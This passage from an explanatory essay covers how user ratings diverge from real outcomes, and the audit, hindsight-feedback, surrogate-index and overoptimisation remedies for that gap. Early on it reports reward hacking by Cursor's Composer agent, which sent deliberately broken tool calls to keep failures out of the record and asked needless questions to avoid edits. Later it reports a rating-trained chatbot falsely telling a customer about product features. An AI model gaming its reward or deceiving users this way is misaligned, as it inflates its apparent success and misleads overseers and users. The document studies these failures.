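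Since August 2026, OpenAI has used a similar measure for ChatGPT's plugins, ranking them by whether people keep using them after installation. A flashy description can persuade people to install a plugin, but it is less likely to keep them using it for months. Still, the measure will make a good plugin for annual tax returns look worse than a mediocre one for daily email.

### Broken tool calls and missing answers

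Composer reads files and runs commands by sending correctly formatted requests, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. A broken call is discarded and has no effect on training, which is equivalent to scoring 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts at hard tasks less common without discouraging broken calls, so broken calls gradually replace them.

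Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. A broken call now loses a full point in this example, so an honest attempt is better if it has any chance of success.

Discarding the failures would also have made Composer look better. Suppose it can complete 90% of 70 easy tasks and 20% of 30 hard ones. If it tries them all, it completes 63 + 6 = 69 out of 100. If it breaks the call on every hard task, Cursor's data contain only the easy ones, and the measured success rate rises to 63/70, or 90%, even though users get six fewer completed tasks.

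Unanswered surveys can inflate an average in the same way, but Cursor's case was worse in one respect, because Composer could remove its failures from the record by itself, while an eBay seller can only discourage a buyer from leaving feedback. Inverse propensity weighting couldn't have corrected this, because once Composer broke the call on every hard task, those tasks had no chance of being scored.

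The remedy, however, was much simpler than for surveys, because a broken call is a failure whatever caused it, and Cursor's software can detect every one. A user who gives no feedback may or may not be satisfied, so counting every such case against the provider, as effective percent positive does, can be unfair.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This second behaviour was harder to classify as a failure, because Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to edit too eagerly. But a quirk in the reward formula meant that the incentive to hold back never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed the fall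 through monitoring and changed the formula until the editing rate stabilised.

Cursor doesn't publish the new formula. Penalising every question would have brought back careless edits. Rewarding the finished task would be better in principle, since a useful question would then raise the reward by leading to a better edit, while a needless one would only delay the result. But rewards for single steps are easier to collect quickly, which matters when the cycle takes five hours.

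### Which failures real users catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because the agent can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores its data. But they argue that reward hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with", because real users want their work done, whereas in a simulation an agent that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

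That last point assumes what needs testing, since both of Cursor's failures happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The failures also give limited support to the claim about users. Cursor's staff found the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, which a simulation could also track. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls. Both habits presumably annoyed users, but annoyance corrects the training only if it affects the reward. The scoring rules had left it out, so Cursor's staff had to find the problem and change the rules.

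Real users do have an advantage when a failure is quick and visible. A programmer whose code won't run will reject the edit or complain, even if no designer of a simulation thought to test for that fault. Users are much less likely to notice:

- a security hole, which has no effect until somebody exploits it
- a bug that appears only in rare conditions, such as on 29 February
- a weakened test, which passes and so makes the code look correct
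- code that hides an error by returning an empty result
- untidy code that works today but will cost a colleague days of effort next year.

These edits would stay in the code and draw no complaints, so they would count as successes on Cursor's measures. For a user who can't or doesn't read the code, the code is close to a credence good.

The short release cycle makes this worse, because it makes it harder to learn from bugs that surface slowly. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, so Cursor can train and release quickly enough to correct a visible fault the same day. But if a bug takes 30 days to surface, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then. To penalise the mistake, it would have to train on a month-old example, the kind of data that Jackson and colleagues try to avoid.

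Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before reporting back, and users to judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This should make needless questions and abandoned tasks easier to detect. But a user who receives six hours' worth of code at once will probably read less of it line by line, so more of the hidden faults may go unnoticed.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Feedback from a team with careful reviewers would train its agent to write code that passes review. If a team accepts nearly everything, its agent would learn very little about quality, even though the high acceptance rate would look like satisfaction.

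## Ways to check a satisfaction score against the outcome

Cursor could look for hidden bugs by having engineers review a random sample of the edits that users kept. A tutoring service could look up the exam results of a few hundred students. These checks usually cost too much to run on every match, so an operator has to learn as much as possible from limited outcome data or limit the harm an unchecked score can do.

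### Audit a random sample

Suppose a tutoring service has 10,000 students and a model that uses their ratings, attendance and homework to predict who will pass. It predicts an overall pass rate of 80%. The service then picks 200 students at random and checks their results. The model predicted that 79% of them would pass, but only 62% did. Since the sample is random, the model probably overestimates the overall pass rate by about 17 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.79) = 0.63.

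Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method, which builds on a technique that survey statisticians already used. If *f* is the prediction and *y* the outcome, the estimate is

(average of *f* over all cases) + (average of *y* − *f* over the audited cases),

and with *N* cases and *n* audits its standard error is about

√(σ<sub>error</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>prediction</sub>²/*N*).

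If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, the first term gives a standard error of 0.032. The second term adds almost nothing because *N* is so large. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is therefore about 57% to 69%, well below the 80% the model predicted.

The audit contributes more to this result than the model does. The 200 exam results alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 0.034, and adding the predictions improves precision only about as much as 30 extra audits would. If the predictions were better, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would fall to 0.021. Without a model, the service would need over 500 audits to match that.

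Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the audit alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies every prediction by a number λ, where 0 ignores the model and 1 gives the original method. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same estimator to the cost of human annotation.

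The method assumes that the audited cases are a random sample and that the model didn't train on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses data on house prices to show what happens when these assumptions fail. Reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. When the chance of observing an outcome depended on the outcome itself, every method gave biased estimates, including a plain average of the observed cases. In the tutoring example, 124 of the 200 audited students passed and 76 failed. If half of those who failed refused to give their results, the pass rate among the rest would be 124/162, or 77%. The service would at least know that 38 results were missing and that the true pass rate for its sample was between 62% and 81%.

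An audit of the overall average can also miss errors that matter for matching. In the example of the two tutors from the start, a model that uses only whether each student was satisfied predicts a 67.5% chance of passing for satisfied students and 30% for the others. Its average prediction for all 200 students is 60%, which equals the true pass rate, so the audit would find no error. But the model predicts a pass rate of 64% for Tutor A and 56% for Tutor B, when the true rates are 50% and 70%.

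The service therefore has to make the correction separately for each tutor, which takes many exam results. Auditing 50 students each for tutors A and B would measure the gap between them with a standard error of about nine points, just enough to show that B is ahead. A marketplace with 5,000 tutors would need 250,000 exam results to do the same for all of them. With fewer results, it could compare the tenth of tutors that its software recommends most with the tenth it recommends least, which would show whether the ranking is useful. It would also have to repeat the audit from time to time, because the model's errors may change when the software starts matching students differently.

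### Ask again once the consequences are known

When an operator can't look up the outcome, users may be able to report it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such hindsight feedback changes what a chatbot learns. In the main task, the chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see all the products' features. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy, and rates the chatbot.

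One version of the chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the product met the requirement. A larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened after each decision, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers calculated a true utility for each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

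During training on immediate ratings, the ratings rose while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer that two of the three products had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
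|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, with the worse one slightly ahead. Their scores on a second question, asked a few moments later, differed by more than a point.

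Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues argue that this can work even if the simulator makes mistakes, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects the simulated result. So the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That is a good reason to expect less deception, but the chatbot could still learn a consistent bias from the simulator, such as one towards expensive brands.

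The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate, because it's easy to check whether a product has a feature such as 8K resolution. Simulating the effect of a year's tutoring would require knowing what makes tutoring work. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product, as the simulated booking assistant learned to do.

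Asking real users for feedback later gets fewer replies and slows training, which would be a serious problem for a company that releases a new model every five hours. Waiting may not help at all for credence goods.

### Predict the outcome from early signals

An operator can estimate a long-term outcome from signals that arrive sooner. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this by combining an experiment with older data. The experiment records who got a change and what their early signals were. The older data record early signals and long-term outcomes, but not who got the change. The operator uses the older data to calculate the average outcome for people with each combination of early signals and background characteristics. This average, called the surrogate index, is the predicted outcome for similar people in the experiment. The difference in the average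 index between the experiment's two groups is the estimated long-term effect.

The method needs three conditions. Assignment in the experiment must be as good as random, and the relation between signals and outcome must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. If *W* is the change, *Y* the long-term outcome, *S* the early signals and *X* the background characteristics, then

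*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*,

which means that among people with the same signals and background, knowing who got the change tells us nothing more about the outcome. Everything the change does to the outcome has to show up in the early signals. Nobody can test this from the two datasets, because neither contains both the change and the outcome.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and predicted them using the link between early and later results in three other places. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters came close to the programme's true long-term effect. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data.

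That programme was not designed to make the first six quarters look good, but a surrogate index can mislead when a system is trained to raise the early measure. Suppose a tutoring service's records show that 80% of students who pass a practice test in week four go on to pass the exam, compared with 40% of the rest. Half its students pass the practice test, so 60% pass the exam. The service then trains its software to raise practice results, and the practice pass rate rises to 75%. The surrogate index predicts an exam pass rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. But if the software achieved this by favouring tutors who rehearse the practice questions, the extra students who pass may be no better prepared than before, in which case the exam pass rate stays at 60%.

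Surrogacy and comparability have both failed here. The software has raised the practice test pass rate in a way that doesn't affect exam results, so passing the practice test no longer predicts passing the exam as well as it did in the old records. Only 67% of those who pass the practice test now pass the exam, but the service won't find this out until the exam results arrive.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Past experiments may show that seven-day engagement predicts 60-day engagement, but a team that then sends users a notification every seven days will raise the first without necessarily affecting the second. The participants generally agreed that an index built from past experiments works well only for changes like the ones those experiments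 tested.

Early signals can mislead even when nobody games them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unrecorded trait may affect both the signals and the outcome. People with a lot of free time, for example, may use an app heavily this week and still be using it next year. An analyst who overlooks this will overestimate how much a rise in this week's use improves retention, and may even predict a gain when the true effect is a loss.

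For ordinary product changes, early results are usually a fair guide to later ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day and 63-day results in 200 tests at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement is easier to reach if many changes have no detectable effect. Among the changes that would have been launched based on the 63-day results, the early data identified 79% by one measure and 65% by another. Most participants in the workshop also thought effects seldom change sign over time.

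However, the exceptions include changes to content quality, where satisfaction and engagement are most likely to conflict. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' rankings, including one against clickbait. After a month those users were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's by three months.

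Optimising an index can be useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), choosing whom to target by a surrogate index for 18-month revenue worked better than choosing by revenue in the first one to six months. Targeting by short-term revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice. An index that weighs several signals by their relation to the outcome is harder to distort than any one of them. But an operator can only find out whether the index still works by running some experiments long enough to see the outcome, and the workshop's participants thought even a few of these were worthwhile.

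### Reward the measured part less

When nobody can measure the outcome well enough for any of these checks, an operator can optimise less strongly for the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can be the best policy even when the score is accurate. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on their students' test results may work harder on the basic skills that the test covers and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

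In their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

(*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>²/*C*<sub>22</sub>)).

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The *C* terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes, and *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus if the measure is noisy (σ²) or the worker dislikes risk (*r*).

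Suppose an extra hour of exam practice is worth 1 unit to students and an hour of real teaching is worth 1.5. If each hour of practice displaces 0.8 hours of teaching, the numerator is 1 − (0.8 × 1.5) = −0.2, so any positive bonus for exam practice does harm, even though the practice is useful. If the two activities helped each other, *C*<sub>12</sub> would be negative and a larger bonus would make sense.

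Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that the best contract pays a fixed wage when the worker cares only about the total amount of effort and the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part. A tutor might willingly work 20 hours a week for a flat salary and divide the time as the service asks. With a bonus for good ratings, the same tutor might work 25 hours but spend them all on whatever raises ratings.

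This result applies directly to the people in a matching system, such as tutors, freelancers and doctors. It applies less well to the software, because it relies on people doing some good work without a bonus, and an untrained algorithm doesn't do good work by default. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is its behaviour before anyone trained it on ratings, which the developer can preserve by limiting how much the training changes it.

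Another solution in the paper is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A tutoring service could do this by having someone other than the tutor set and mark the tests.

### How far to push a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as training optimises harder for an imperfect score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. It labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels to predict its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against the proxies and checked its replies with the gold model.

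They measured how far optimisation had moved the chatbot by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. The gold score then followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and then declines. With reinforcement learning the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>.

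If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-*n* reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 22,000 raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so the drop would not show up in it.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

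Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn straight from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

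√min(log *M*, *K*).

Optimising beyond a *K* of about log *M* therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In the experiments, *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. By this formula, that 500-fold increase in feedback supports only about twice the divergence and 1.4 times the gain. The formula fitted the results far better than one in which gains grow with *M* or its square root, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

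These experiments all measure how badly a model predicts satisfaction ratings. They leave out the main problem with real ratings, which is that they may differ from what is good for the user. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation. An operator who stopped optimising exactly when satisfaction peaked would have the most satisfied users, but could still have students who fail.

Laidlaw and colleagues allow for any kind of gap between the proxy and the true goal, as long as the two correlate under the system's ordinary behaviour. If that correlation is *r*, and both scores are in standard deviations, they prove that

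true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

where χ² is another measure of how far the system has moved from its ordinary behaviour. Suppose *r* is 0.8. A proxy gain of 1 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.8 but χ² to 9, the guaranteed gain is zero.

The χ² measure rises steeply when a system often enters situations that used to be rare, where the old correlation is least reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend applying it to the situations a system reaches, as well as to the choices it makes in each one. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Training without a penalty on a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin lowered the true score from −73 to −599 (in thousands). A KL penalty on individual doses kept the score at −73, and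 a χ² penalty on the situations reached raised it to −48, close to the −43 from training on the true goal.

For a matching system, this suggests monitoring who is matched with whom over months, because many small ranking changes can leave some providers with no customers. The guarantee still depends on choosing the right correlation, which in the two-tutor example means comparing tutors instead of students.

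### Keep one measure out of training

To find the peak of the curve, an operator needs a measure of the outcome that training doesn't influence. If the training score rises while this held-out measure falls, the system is probably exploiting the score. Even a measure that seems close to the true outcome should stay out of training. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true goal in their chatbot experiment. They didn't train on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could exploit it too.

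The held-out measure must also have different weaknesses from the training score. For example, exam results would be a better check on a tutor's ratings than a second survey. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not meet this requirement.

Even a measure kept out of the algorithm can become misleading if managers use it to decide what to launch. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of its software, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring version would typically appear about 1.9 points better than average. If the team launches that version and reports the 1.9 points as a gain, it is reporting only luck. The team could detect this by testing the version again on new users.

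A new test won't help if the measure is flawed. If easy lessons keep students, and the team launches whichever version keeps the most students for four months, the lessons may be much easier after ten launches, even though no algorithm trained on retention. The optimisation happens through the launch decisions, much as it happened through population-based training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

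The measure stays useful for longer if the team uses it only to reject bad versions. Suppose the team rejects a version only if its result is more than two points below zero, and chooses among the rest on other grounds. Nearly all of the 20 equally good versions would pass, and the launched version's result would overstate its quality by only about 0.06 points on average. Repeated rejections still favour versions that happen to suit the measure, but much more weakly than always choosing the top scorer does.

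A stricter precaution is to keep another measure that the operator never uses to decide launches, and to check it perhaps once a year. For example, the operator could leave a small random group of users on an old version and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. This requires maintaining two systems and withholding real improvements from some people. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies' existing long experiments are a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is obviously large. Those experiments therefore include few very bad changes, which are the ones an operator most needs its measures to detect.

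### Matching the remedy to the problem

None of these methods deals with all five ways a rating can diverge from an outcome. The table includes remedies from the earlier cases.

| Problem | What helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users are satisfied although the outcome is poor | Random audits; asking again later; a surrogate index checked by long experiments; less reward for the score | Outcomes that nobody can observe, even later |
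| Answers misstate satisfaction | Reworded scales; revealing both reviews simultaneously; anonymous answers | Leniency that returns once answers affect someone's income |
| Dissatisfied users don't answer | Propensity weighting; effective percent positive; following up a random sample until nearly everyone replies | Reasons for silence that the records don't contain |
| The system gets ratings only for the matches it makes | Random exploration; recording the probability of each match | Providers who never had a chance of being matched |
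| The system changes the rater | Long experiments with a comparison group; limits on how far the system moves from its earlier behaviour; outcome measures that don't depend on users' tastes | Changes that take longer than the experiment or also reach the comparison group |
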